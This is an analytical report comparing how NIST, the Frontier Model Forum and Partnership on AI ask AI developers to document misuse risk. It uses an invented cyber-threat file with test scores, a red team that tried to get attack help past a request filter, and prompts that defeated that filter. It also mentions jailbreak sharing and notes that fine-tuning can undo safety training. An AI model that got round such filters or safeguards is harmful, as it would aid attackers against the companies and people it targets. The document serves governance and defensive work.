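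After release, the developer summarises how it monitors each distribution channel, how it checks that the monitoring works, and how it responds to incidents, including who is responsible for each part of the response. Other items under objective 6 are a vulnerability disclosure policy, the terms of any bounty for finding flaws, and the process for giving trusted researchers a version with fewer safeguards. The developer should also have a safe harbour policy, a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who act in good faith and follow the disclosure policy.

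One item, which NIST marks "for internal use", covers possible limitations of the tests and safeguards, possible deficiencies in the risk management process, and errors the developer has found in its own disclosures. Executives deciding on the next release should read this record first, because it contains what the developer has most reason to leave out of a public report.

### A file for one cyber threat

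The extract below documents the threat behind entry R-17, criminals using the API to break into company networks. The details are invented.

| Record and practice | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proxy model (1.1) | The developer's previous model, which solved 7 of the same 40 tasks without safeguards. Forecast for the new model: 8 to 11 |
| Threat profile (1.2) | Three criminals with ordinary skills want to steal a company's data and demand payment. They use the model to find weak systems, break in and move through the network. The company's customers lose their privacy and the company loses business |
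| Risk assessment (1.3) | With existing tools, finding weak systems takes 20% of the group's time. Full automation would allow up to 25% more attacks. Low confidence |
| Mitigation plan (2.1, 2.2) | Request filter and usage logs. If the model solves more than 4 of 40 tasks with them, delay release and repair the filter |
| Security (3.1, 3.2) | Two employees must approve any copying of the weights. Penetration test report attached |
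| Capability tests (4.1) | Without safeguards: finding weak systems, 7 of 15; breaking in, 4 of 15; moving through the network, 1 of 10. Five attempts per task; prompts, settings and tools attached |
| Link to the threat (4.1) | The tasks need similar skills to a real attack, but the test networks are small and nobody defends them |
| Red team (4.2) | Six people, four of them professional network testers; 200 hours in total. API access and a description of the filter. Goal: get help with an attack past the filter |
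| Safeguard evidence (5.1) | With safeguards: 2 of 40, both in finding weak systems. Red-team report attached |
| Decision (5.2, 5.3) | Release through the API, without fine-tuning. The head of safety accepts the risk because the result is within the limit and the logs should reveal repeated attempts |
| Monitoring (6.1) | Automated scan of requests; staff review suspicious accounts. Monthly test with planted requests |
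| Incident response (6.2) | The security lead can suspend accounts; the head of safety can restrict the model |

The breakdown by step is more useful than the total of 12. The model helps most with finding weak systems and little once a criminal is inside the network, so the developer could concentrate its monitoring on the first step. The total also exceeded the forecast of 8 to 11, which is a reason to trust the next forecast less.

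Suppose the file recorded only that the model solved 2 of 40 cyber tasks after 200 hours of red-teaming. Without a threat profile, nobody could tell whether the tasks resembled anything a criminal would do. If all 40 involved one kind of programming error, the result would be weak evidence about the model's ability to exploit flaws in systems that manage passwords and access.

Even the fuller file has a weakness in its red team. The six testers had about 33 hours each, or about 200 in total, while three criminals working 40 hours a week for three months would have about 1,560, nearly eight times as many. The testers made up some of this difference because they had a description of the filter, which criminals would have to work out for themselves. The developer should explain in the file why it thinks this advantage is enough to offset the shorter testing time. If it can't, it should pay for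 more testing or treat the result as weaker evidence.

A file can also go out of date when the developer changes how it offers the model. If customers could fine-tune the example model through the API, they might weaken its safeguards, and the result of 2 out of 40 would no longer describe what they could do. NIST therefore asks developers to document the level of access and the assessed risk for each deployment.

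### The transparency report

Much of objective 7 concerns the transparency report, a regularly updated public report on misuse risks and how the developer manages them. NIST makes seven recommendations for it:

1. Share the methods and results of evaluations from before and after deployment, in as much detail as possible without endangering public safety.
2. Describe the safeguards and how they apply in each distribution channel, without making them ineffective.
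3. Share information about training data that matters for misuse, such as its sources and how the developer filtered it, when possible.
4. Explain what companies that build on the model should do to manage misuse risk.
5. Share relevant details of how the organisation assesses risks and makes development and deployment decisions.
6. Make the reports public, include the key information on misuse risk, and update them regularly, for example with each major version.
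7. Consider aligning the reports with public commitments, such as the G7 code of conduct and the commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit.

A system card can serve as a transparency report. NIST cites OpenAI's GPT-4 system card as an example in its notes to the first recommendation. But a card that the developer never updates can't include post-release evaluations, so it would meet only part of that recommendation.

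The first three recommendations expressly allow a developer to withhold some information. The fourth doesn't, which makes sense because customers can't take precautions they haven't heard about. The developer of the example model could publish the two test results, the size of the red team and a general description of the filter, but withhold the prompts that got past the filter. It would struggle to justify leaving out the result of 12 of 40, because that number would help an attacker very little.

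NIST doesn't set a minimum length or level of detail. The only documentation item for this practice is "a public transparency report", which a developer could produce by writing one sentence on each of the seven points. To find out whether the developer followed the guidance, a reader has to compare the report with the recommendations.

### Sharing with other organisations and reporting misuse

The developer should also give more detailed information, as appropriate, to other developers, its customers and others in the supply chain. NIST recommends at least as much detail as the documentation items describe. It also recommends sharing threat profiles so that organisations can build common knowledge and save resources. The developer then keeps a summary of who receives information and what kind of information they receive.

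Customers can build on this information in their own work on misuse. For instance, a company that connects the example model to network-scanning tools needs to know that the model is best at finding weak systems. Outside evaluators may want to see the threat profiles, test methods, safeguard evidence and monitoring records.

The developer defines which misuse incidents it will report, puts verified reports into a standard format, and sends them to relevant outsiders, such as public incident databases and other developers. The documentation describes this process and gives an example of an incident and who would be told about it. NIST doesn't set a deadline, but developers covered by California's SB 53 must meet the reporting deadlines in that law.

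### Deciding who sees which records

NIST lets the developer decide whether most of the 36 documentation items are public, restricted or internal. The transparency report is public, and NIST also recommends publishing the vulnerability disclosure and safe harbour policies. If details are sensitive, the developer can share less or give them only to national security authorities.

This can be hard to apply to threat profiles. NIST recommends sharing information about them with the public, but in its appendix on chemical and biological misuse it suggests that detailed profiles may be suitable only for a limited group. It puts the following in the same category:

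- risk estimates for particular scenarios
- new ways of causing harm that the assessment uncovered
- detailed steps for acquiring or using a weapon
- information about specific pathogens.

The developer can more safely publish its general method, broad categories of attacker, the factors it used to set priorities, and how it chose its experts. NIST also warns that pieces of information can be more dangerous when combined.

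NIST favors more openness about cyber-attack risks, because security researchers can point out mistaken assumptions if they see the analysis. Where possible, the developer should share its full process for assessing risk and the resulting estimates. If that would reveal too much, the developer can still publish its methods, data sources and open questions.

For the threat behind R-17, the public could see the type of criminal, the three steps of the attack and the scores for each. Trusted evaluators could also see the tasks and the prompts that defeated the filter. The developer could tell other API providers how it recognises suspicious accounts, but it shouldn't publish this because criminals would change their behaviour. The public report should at least state that the developer withheld something and why, so that readers don't mistake withheld information for a gap in the testing.

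### What changed from the July 2024 draft

NIST's first draft had 21 practices and 32 documentation items. For the second, NIST added appendices on evaluation methods, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber-attacks. It also gave more attention to marginal risk, open models and other companies in the supply chain. The cyber appendix alone makes the second draft much more useful for a file like the one above.

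However, NIST also weakened several provisions that would have helped outsiders hold a developer to account.

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Document the thresholds for unacceptable misuse risk | Document the criteria for choosing safeguards |
| Red team | Rely on independent external experts | Consider independence among other factors |
| Red-team records | Results at different levels of access, and a summary of the team's strategies | A high-level summary of results, with the team's feedback |
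| Deployment with too much risk | Modify, delay or cancel it | Modify or delay it |
| Sharing information on risk management | Recipients should be independent and able to disclose deficiencies publicly | No such recommendation |
| Reports to outsiders | Incidents and hazards | Incidents of misuse |
| Transparency report | Evaluations from before deployment; no documentation item | Evaluations from before and after deployment; the report itself is a documentation item |

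The change on sharing information may matter most to the public. In July 2024, NIST described the purpose of sharing as promoting accountability, so recipients had to be free to reveal failings. In the second draft, the purpose is to advance the science of AI safety. A developer could now follow the recommendation by sharing its records only with business partners who have signed confidentiality agreements, and people outside that group might never learn of a problem.

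A few changes help outsiders. NIST extended the advice on handling concerns from employees and contractors to the public, and it added the two policies for outside researchers to the documentation. It also replaced "model theft" with "unauthorised access", a broader phrase that more clearly covers someone who uses a model on the developer's servers without copying it.

### What commenters asked for

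Schuett, Williams, Buhl and colleagues (2024) make the most detailed suggestions about records in their *Comments on the Initial Public Draft of NIST AI 800-1*. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an Oxford research organisation that belonged to NIST's consortium, but wrote in a personal capacity. NIST doesn't attribute changes in the second draft to particular commenters, so readers can't tell how much any of these suggestions influenced the text.

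Their main concern was the advice on thresholds. A risk threshold sets a limit on the probability and severity of harm, such as a 1% chance per year of contributing to an attack that costs $100 million. A capability threshold, such as the example developer's limit of 4 out of 40 tasks, is based on what the model can do.

Schuett and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled because they are about harm itself, but they think estimates of that harm are still too unreliable to base release decisions on. They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which a developer can test more reliably.

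NIST moved partly in this direction. In the second draft, developers match safeguards to anticipated capabilities, which resembles a capability threshold. But developers don't have to set a limit in advance, and NIST replaced "risk thresholds" with "risk tolerances" without defining the new term. The GovAI researchers had wanted better thresholds, but the second draft gives outside readers no particular threshold to look for.

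They also suggested that developers of the most capable models write a safety case before release. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear operators and aviation companies already write them. In a safety case for the example model, the developer would have to explain why 2 of 40 tasks, 200 hours of testing and the usage logs together make the release acceptable. NIST didn't adopt the term, but its items on the adequacy of safeguards and the basis for deployment cover similar ground. A developer could combine them into one argument, which would make a missing step easier to notice.

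On transparency, Schuett and colleagues asked for three additions:

- a description in the transparency report of where and how people use the model, including usage trends
- direct reports to the government on some misuse risks before release
- reports of near misses.

None of the seven recommendations for transparency reports covers usage trends. NIST mentions national security authorities as possible recipients of sensitive documentation and encourages cooperation on chemical and biological threats, but it doesn't recommend routinely notifying governments before a release. The researchers' argument for such notice is persuasive for cyber-attacks, because a government that knew an upcoming model would be useful to criminals could strengthen its defences before its release.

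NIST, however, dropped "hazards" from the reporting practice, so the practice no longer explicitly covers near misses. If a criminal got working attack code from the example model but the target had already fixed the flaw, the developer could choose not to report the event, even though other developers could learn from it.

Industry had a different concern, that NIST was asking for things nobody yet knew how to do well. In its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), which represents nearly 400 companies, asked NIST to provide technical guidance where it existed and to label the other practices "aspirational". SIIA also objected that the draft treated all dual-use models alike.

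NIST answers the first point in a footnote to the second draft, saying that where the science makes an objective difficult to achieve fully, the practices may serve mainly to make progress towards it. NIST didn't identify which practices this applies to, although the new appendices describe many of the methods as immature. On the second point, NIST now accepts that implementation may vary with a developer's size and resources, and leaves it to each organisation to decide what is proportionate to the risk.

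The GovAI researchers also wanted the guidance to vary, but with clearer boundaries. They estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models that met the technical part of the definition, though few, if any, posed serious risks. They suggested more extensive practices for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and less extensive ones for the rest. This would have given small developers a reason to write shorter threat profiles, while making it harder for large developers to justify doing so. The second draft has no such threshold, so a developer that keeps brief documentation should record why it considered more detail unnecessary.

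## Reporting evaluations and safeguards as the Frontier Model Forum advises

NIST lists the records of misuse risk that a developer should keep, but lets the developer decide who sees most of them. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members train frontier models, has published advice on how to run evaluations, write them up and share the results.

The Frontier Model Forum had issued 18 issue briefs and five technical reports by September 2026, according to its *Publications* page. Three of the briefs and three of the reports, all published between July 2024 and August 2025, contain most of the advice on documentation. In the briefs, the Forum mostly writes "should" or "we recommend". In the technical reports, it mostly describes what its members already do, so a developer that does less hasn't departed from any recommendation.

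### What goes in the safety framework

In *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (November 2024), the Forum advises developers on what to tell the public before they train a model. A safety framework "should":

- identify risks from advanced capabilities in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and in cyber-attacks
- define the thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and explain why the developer chose them
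- describe how and when the developer will test models against those thresholds
- describe the safeguards planned for each threshold, as far as possible without weakening them.

The Forum also asks for a process for updating the framework and a commitment to pause development or public deployment if the risk remains too high after safeguards are applied.

The wording is weaker on results. Developers "should also consider committing to sharing" information about their risk assessments publicly, "as appropriate". The developer of the example model could therefore publish its limit of 4 of 40 cyber-attack tasks, consider publishing its result of 2 of 40, decide not to, and still have followed the brief.

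### Writing up tests and safeguards

*Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (July 2024) was the Forum's first advice on testing, and it is worded as recommendations ("we recommend"). Most of it is about how to design tests, but it affects what the developer has to record. For example, the Forum recommends testing both the underlying model and the system with its safeguards, so the developer of the example model would have two results to record, 12 of 40 and 2 of 40. The Forum also recommends trying several wordings of each prompt.

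The Forum recommends "a nuanced approach" to disclosure. Publishing the whole test helps outside experts judge it, but the questions may then end up in the training data of later models and make those models' scores hard to trust. The Forum calls it "promising" to publish some of the prompts or data and hide the rest. The example developer might publish 5 of its 40 tasks, which would let a security specialist see whether they resemble real attacks.

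The April 2025 report, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, describes three ways to find out whether a model has a dangerous ability:

- A relative assessment compares the model with an earlier one that the developer has already judged.
- A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model can do a step that experts think holds attackers back.
- A threat simulation has people work through much of an attack scenario, some with the model and some without it.

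Reports on a bottleneck assessment "may include" error margins, how the developer chose the threshold, why a given score does or doesn't mean the bottleneck is removed, and how the scores relate to real harm. These are useful headings for internal decision-makers, but "may" makes all of them optional.

The Forum is similarly cautious about preregistration, saying that "some developers may also at times choose" to write down their questions, scoring rules and planned analysis before testing starts. Preregistration would stop the example developer from quietly raising its limit from 4 tasks to 6 after seeing a result of 5. The Forum warns that it may sometimes be undesirable, since testers often discover flaws in a new test only while running it. This is a weak reason for having no plan on file, because testers could be allowed to change the plan as long as they record when and why they did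 so.

The Frontier Model Forum reports in *Frontier Mitigations* (June 2025) that "some developers have begun to explore" structured documentation of safeguards, inspired by safety cases. The Forum's example is Anthropic's Claude 4 report, which explains the design of the safeguards, why Anthropic considered the residual risk low enough, and what it must keep doing to keep them effective.

The developer also writes down the assumptions behind its safety claims. For the example model, one assumption would be that repeated attempts show up in usage logs. An outsider could then question that assumption.

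Outside assessors need more detail than the public. In *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025), the Forum describes what they need for three kinds of review:

| Review | Documents the assessor needs |
|---|---|
| Repeating the tests | The original procedures, from exact prompts to scoring rules |
| Reviewing the method | Test specifications, the reasons for the design, scoring rules and statistical methods |
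| Reviewing the whole safety argument | Risk analysis, test evidence, thresholds and the criteria for accepting risk |

The Forum describes its report as covering "current and emerging practices rather than prescribed standards", although some of the wording is firm. For instance, the Forum says that a review of the method "requires documentation of evaluation designs". It also advises giving assessors only the minimum information necessary. If the developer decides what is necessary, an assessor may never learn about a record that would have changed the conclusion. The Forum also warns that documents describe how safeguards are meant to work, which may differ from how they work in use. An assessor who reads the description of the example model's filter still has to attack the filter to find out whether it works.

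The Forum's 2026 publications mostly concern particular risks, such as those from AI agents. The most relevant one for the example model is a February report on managing advanced cyber risks. The Forum has also released a method for rating cyber jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to help with an attack despite its safeguards. The developer could use this method to compare the prompts that got past its filter, instead of only counting them.

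### Three tiers for biological evaluations

*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) contains the Forum's most specific advice on who should see which information. It covers benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies.

| Tier | Who may see the information | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Anyone | Research question, scientific field, general method, participants' expertise, models tested\*, example tasks\*, method of analysis\*, main results\*, limitations; full methods and results for public benchmarks |
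| 2. Trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors and go-betweens | Full threat models\*, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results\*, how testers enhanced the model's abilities\* |
| 3. Private | The developer and others who need the information to manage the risk, including government agencies where appropriate | Specific vulnerabilities\*, training data that improved the model's biology, private test datasets |

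An asterisk means the tier may change with the result. The developer starts with the usual tier for each piece of information, then considers whether the result would make that information dangerous to share.

A government agency can receive the second tier as a member of a trusted network, and it may receive information from the third if it needs that information to act, but no tier is reserved for governments. The Forum doesn't recommend sending every result to a government, so an agency may depend on the developer to recognise that a result matters.

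The Forum introduces its list for public reports with "may include", but uses "should" for most of the items. For example, reports "should clearly state the research question" and "should acknowledge limitations". The Forum also describes its recommendations as "general rather than absolute". A reader can reasonably criticise a report with no limitations section, but the developer may have a good reason for leaving out an example task.

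Sharing biological details can create two kinds of hazard. An information hazard is accurate information that could help someone cause harm, such as the solution to a laboratory problem. An attention hazard draws attention to a danger people might not have thought of, even without explaining how to cause the harm. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends sharing information more widely only with high confidence that doing so won't create either hazard. According to its *AI-Bio Workstream* page, the Forum publishes its own material on biological threats only after domain experts have reviewed it.

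NIST's greater openness about cyber-attacks is easier to defend because companies can repair flawed software, whereas nobody can recall a dangerous laboratory method once it is public. Developers can also repair their own models, so the Forum allows wider sharing of a vulnerability once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

### One invented result in the three tiers

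Suppose the developer of the example model wants to know whether the model could help a beginner with biology problems that usually need a specialist. Testers write 50 private questions about laboratory work. Specialists answer 30 correctly on average, and the model answers 22 without safeguards and 3 with them. A red-team member also finds a phrasing that gets requests past the filter. All these details are invented.

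In the first tier, the system card could include the research question, the field ("biology"), the kind of test, the specialists' level of training and the three scores. It should also have one example question, with any hazardous detail removed, and explain how testers marked the answers.

A few sentences should cover the limitations. If the 50 questions were a random sample of the problems that matter, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true score without safeguards would run from about 31% to 58%. The specialists averaged 60%, so the model may be closer to them than the scores of 22 and 30 suggest. Written answers also don't show whether a beginner could do the work in a laboratory.

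In the second tier, a government agency or another developer could receive the threat model behind the questions, the full method, and an analysis of which problems the model handled best. The recipient could also learn which tools and prompts the testers used to get the best performance from the model.

The 50 questions, the phrasing that got past the filter and the details of the biological training data belong in the third tier. Once engineers have fixed the filter, the developer could tell other companies about the phrasing so they can check their own models.

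Suppose the next model answers 35 questions correctly, more than the specialists. The Forum notes that a developer whose model has crossed a capability threshold may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than the overall level of risk. If the model instead answered only 10 correctly, some experts would want the developer to publish more than usual, because outsiders would need to check its claim that the model lacks an ability. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025) contains the Forum's initial guidance on the evidence for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

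As a result, the public may learn the least about the models that developers are most worried about. Withholding a detailed analysis of what a model can do is sensible, because the analysis could help an attacker. It is harder to justify withholding the size of the test or the names of the outside assessors. The developer could publish those even for a dangerous model, so that readers would at least know how much evidence exists and who has seen it.

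Uplift studies raise a similar problem. In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum describes threat simulations, which are often uplift studies, as the most direct measure of risk widely available. In the tiers, it recommends sharing the detailed methods of uplift studies only within trusted networks or keeping them private. The public may therefore be unable to check these more persuasive studies, though it can inspect a standard benchmark in full.

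### What members tell one another

The Forum also runs an arrangement for exchanging information that members don't want to publish. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* dates from March 2025, when all the member firms had signed. The agreement is voluntary and covers three subjects:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model
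- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

If the developer of the example model were a member, it could share the prompts that got past its filter. The recipients could use them only for the nine purposes listed in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026), which include testing models, improving safeguards and doing safety research. The companies compete with one another, so a developer is unlikely to share a weakness if a rival can use it for anything else.

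The Forum has described the results publicly only in general terms. In its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, it said that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. In May it added that this had led to "concrete safety and security improvements". Neither publication gives the number of reports shared or an example of a weakness that one company fixed because another had warned it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had already called the details of the agreement's implementation and use unclear. The list of permitted uses answers part of that criticism, but the public still can't tell how often companies use the arrangement.

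The Forum wants to keep this exchange separate from mandatory incident reporting, in which a company notifies a government authority. It argues that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. It recommends precise definitions of a reportable incident and deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis. It also considers voluntary channels generally better for near misses. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) includes the slides the Forum used to present the distinction between sharing and reporting at a workshop two days after publishing the brief.

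The concern about discouraging candour is reasonable, but the Forum's members are among the companies that would have to report. If companies share near misses only through a voluntary channel for members, a regulator may not hear of a pattern until someone gets hurt. A better arrangement might let companies report near misses to an authority with some protection from penalties, so that they are not discouraged from reporting.

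### Guidance written by the companies it covers

Developers know things about testing that other writers of guidance would struggle to find out. In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum advises checking whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or a model's refusal to answer, and describes how developers keep versions with fewer refusals for this purpose. It also reports that a bottleneck assessment can take from a few days to a couple of weeks. Someone planning a release can use that information, whereas a committee without access to frontier models might ask for a test that no company could finish in time.

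The Frontier Model Forum also acknowledges weaknesses that its members might prefer not to advertise. In *Frontier Mitigations*, it warns that a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes be enough to undo safety training.

Some evidence suggests that the Forum has asked for things not all its members were doing. In its November 2024 brief, it wrote that only a handful of companies had published safety frameworks, and cited examples from three of its six members. By April 2025 it could list frameworks from all six. However, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, may have influenced the companies more than the brief did. The brief drew on these public promises, and the Forum matched each component to one or more of them.

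The main objection is that companies shouldn't set the standard by which others judge them. Requiring consensus can let the most reluctant member decide. According to a footnote to the tiers, for example, many experts wanted developers to disclose publicly how they enhanced a model's abilities during a test, but the Frontier Model Forum put this in the second tier because there was "not sufficient consensus". Without this disclosure, a reader who sees that the example model answered 22 of 50 biology questions can't tell whether the testers spent a month getting the best performance or tried each question once. Publishing the hours spent or the general approach would help, but the Forum presents this only as an option.

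Members' own reports also suggest that the Forum could have asked for a higher common minimum. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a reporting standard from outside the Forum. Each report included useful details that the other two lacked. If one company could publish a detail safely, the others could probably have published the equivalent. The reports came out in spring 2025, soon after the tiers, so they are a poor test of whether the Forum's advice changed anyone's practice.

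The Forum's one means of putting pressure on companies is its membership requirement. To join, a company must demonstrate its safety record through documentation, safety reviews and research, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). But the Forum depends on its members for money, and expelling one of the six over a system card with little detail would be awkward.

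The Forum's publications are therefore more useful for designing a test than for judging whether a developer has disclosed enough. A developer that follows them will probably produce better evidence, but critics need a standard written outside the industry to judge its disclosures.

Some members now want a body with more authority. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are exploring one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the organisation that oversees US brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reported in late September that the AI companies had first wanted federal oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a plan to launch the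 body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, argues that the leading laboratories' calls for stricter safety could help them keep their lead by letting them set rules for everyone else. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports his objection, along with lawyers' warnings that cooperation between the companies could break US competition law. Gomez has a commercial interest too, but Google could easily meet a costly documentation rule that a small company might struggle with. The comparison with FINRA also leaves out an important safeguard, because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA. If the new body has no such supervisor, the companies that write its documentation rules could also decide whether they have met them.

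## Choosing what to disclose under Partnership on AI's guidance

More than 40 institutions, including AI companies, universities and civil society groups, took part in writing Partnership on AI's guidance. It covers workers' pay, human rights and energy use as well as misuse. A developer selects its model type and release type on a website, which then lists practices for that combination.

Partnership on AI (2023) published the first version of its guidance for comment on 24 October 2023. Commenters pointed out that companies that adapt or host a model also share responsibility for it. Partnership on AI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* (2024) describes the response, which included advice for those companies and, in November 2024, three checklists. The checklists cover frontier models behind an API, general-purpose models with open weights, and frontier models that stay closed.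 The website still covers the other combinations of model type and release method, and it sometimes differs from the checklists, so a developer should record which version it used.

### How the matrix works

Partnership on AI divides models into three tiers.

| Tier | Description | Examples given |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised | Built for a narrow task, with less potential for harm in other contexts | Music generators |
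| Advanced | Works in many contexts, produces realistic text, images, audio or video, or could help with serious misuse | Voice imitation, ChatGPT, Claude, GPT-4 |
| Frontier | General-purpose and significantly beyond the current state of the art | "Extremely large multimodal models" |

A developer whose model falls between two tiers should choose the higher one. The frontier tier is narrower than the usual meaning of "frontier model". In 2023 it included no named product, and GPT-4 belonged to the advanced tier.

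There are four types of release:

- Open access: the public can get at least the model's weights.
- Restricted access: people use the model through an API, a cloud platform or the developer's own interface, without receiving a copy.
- Closed development: only the developer's staff and a few outside testers can use the model.
- Research release: the developer shares a model to demonstrate a technique or result, and commercial use would take significant further work.

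Each combination has its own selection from 22 guidelines. A guideline is a heading, such as "Implement incident reporting", with several baseline or recommended practices under it. The matrix below shows how many guidelines the website lists for each combination.

| | Open access | Restricted access | Research release | Closed development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 10 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
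| Advanced | 19 | 19 | 10 | 5 |
| Frontier | None; restrict access first | 22 | 13 | 8 |

The 22 guidelines in the largest cell contain about 60 baseline practices and 40 recommended ones.

Partnership on AI intended its guidance to grow with a model's capability and availability. The number of recommended practices mostly rises with capability, but it doesn't rise from restricted to open access. This is partly because the number doesn't measure how demanding the practices are, and some practices for open models are harder to carry out.

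Some differences between model categories look like editing errors. For specialised models behind an API, the guidance lists enough transparency for outsiders to audit the model and its data as a baseline practice. It only recommends this practice for advanced models, then makes it baseline again for frontier models. Read literally, the guidance sets a stricter minimum on this point for a specialised music generator than for an advanced chatbot.

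### What to record and whom to tell

The table compares the main documentation practices on Partnership on AI's website for three combinations. The first two are possible classifications of the example model, and the third would apply if the developer released the model's weights.

| Practice | Advanced, restricted | Frontier, restricted | Advanced, open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record test methods, results, limitations and fixes | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
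| Write a "pre-systems card" before research begins | Not listed | Baseline | Not listed |
| Write a safety case for developing the model | Not listed | Recommended | Not listed |
| Record each round of development | Not listed | Recommended | Not listed |
| Test whether fine-tuning can defeat the safeguards | Not listed | Not listed | Baseline |
| Publish a "key ingredient list" and test results | Baseline | Baseline, with an exception for harmful details | Baseline |
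| Give downstream companies instructions and limitations | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Be transparent enough for independent audits | Recommended | Baseline | Recommended |
| Report environmental impacts | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Share findings on severe risks to the labour market | Not listed | Baseline | Not listed |
| Notify regulators and partners of critical incidents | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
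| Publish regular data on usage and policy violations | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |

The pre-systems card, the most unusual of these records, describes the planned training data, tests, safety evaluations and development team before research starts. The developer of the example model could use it to preregister its limit of 4 of 40 cyber-attack tasks. In its November 2024 checklist for frontier models behind an API, Partnership on AI says the card is meant to disclose these plans, but the baseline practices are only to write the card, update it and send it to regulators "where required". Sharing it with independent experts is recommended but not part of the baseline, so a developer could meet the baseline without showing the card to anyone outside the company.

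Developers should keep records of their own tests and those by outside evaluators, and use these records in their public reports. The website's list for advanced models in closed development omits this practice. A developer that discarded its results at that stage would still have followed the list, but would lack those results for its public reports if it later released the model.

The public report starts with the key ingredient list, which "can include" the computing power used, the number of parameters, the architecture and the approach to training data. The word "can" lets the developer choose which of these to disclose. The baseline is stricter for tests, for which the developer should disclose its methods, criteria, results, limitations and gaps. The report should include the example model's results both with and without safeguards.

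Documentation for downstream companies should explain the model's suggested uses, its limitations, how to reduce risks and how to build on it safely. For specialised models, this content is only recommended, but following accepted documentation standards is still a baseline practice. A hospital that builds on a specialised model might need the instructions as much as one that builds on a chatbot, so developers shouldn't leave them out just because the model is specialised.

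Partnership on AI is less specific about who else should receive information. It mentions regulators, government bodies, partners, auditors and independent experts, but doesn't sort individual details by audience, as the Frontier Model Forum does for biological tests. The Forum's tiers are more useful to a developer deciding who may see the prompts that defeated its filter.

The incident practices also leave a lot to the developer's judgment. Developers should set up secure channels for reports from staff and outsiders, and notify regulators and partners of critical incidents "according to established criteria". The guidance doesn't define a critical incident or set a deadline, and Partnership on AI acknowledges that baseline practices here are still emerging. It also recommends contributing anonymised data to a shared incident database. California's SB 53 already requires more than the baseline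 from the developers it covers.

### Running the example model through the matrix

The example model is general-purpose, could help with cyber-attacks and is available only through an API. If the API returns only text and code, the model fits the advanced tier with restricted access, and 19 guidelines apply.

Most of the records from the earlier examples are useful here. The risk register's entries on tests and residual risk can supply much of the public report. But the red team of six employees would not be enough, even after 200 hours, because Partnership on AI's baseline includes external red-teaming by independent experts. The developer also needs records on subjects that the cyber-threat file doesn't cover, such as human rights, energy use and the pay of people who label training data.

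Suppose an update lets the model run commands on customers' computers through the API. One criterion for the frontier tier is that a model can carry out commands or act directly in the real world through a released interface, so the developer would move to the list of 22 guidelines. The additional guidelines cover responsible iteration (starting small and testing at each stage), the pre-systems card and risks to the labour market. The developer has already trained this model, so it can write a real pre-systems card only for the next one.

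Partnership on AI encourages developers to return to the guidance after significant updates, such as adding a new modality or connecting a model to live databases. A developer that classified the example model only at launch could miss a later change in its classification.

### The same model with open weights

If the example model stays in the advanced tier, an open-weight release has the same 19 headings but different practices under some of them:

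- The developer publishes a licence that prohibits harmful uses. It no longer has identity checks, rate limits and a request filter for people who run their own copies.
- Testers check before release whether someone could defeat the safeguards through further training.
- Monitoring relies on public feedback, such as forum posts and comments on code-sharing sites, because the developer can't see how people use their own copies.
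- Retiring the model means ending support, stopping hosting or changing the licence. The developer can't take back copies that people have already downloaded.

The head of safety had accepted the risk of cyber-attacks partly because usage logs should reveal repeated attempts. Those logs wouldn't exist for downloaded copies, so the developer would have to make the decision again. The result of 2 of 40 would also be weak evidence of how a copy without the filter would behave, so the developer would have to give much more weight to the 12.

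Partnership on AI's November 2024 checklist for open models groups 15 measures under preventing, detecting and responding to misuse, and assigns each one to the companies best placed to carry it out. For example, a hosting service could check whether a model's documentation covers its training data, performance and known limitations. If people mostly run downloaded copies, hosting services might be better placed than the developer to publish usage data. The checklist also describes the drawbacks of many measures, such as the difficulty of enforcing a licence against someone who has a private copy.

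This division of work is more realistic than expecting the developer to control every copy, but the checklist is weaker as a minimum for the developer. It doesn't separate baseline from recommended practices, and much of it uses "can" or "could". For example, the website treats internal testing as baseline, while the checklist says model providers "can" do it. The checklist also has no separate measure for the key ingredient list. A developer that releases weights would do better to use the website's list as its minimum and the checklist to decide what to ask of others.

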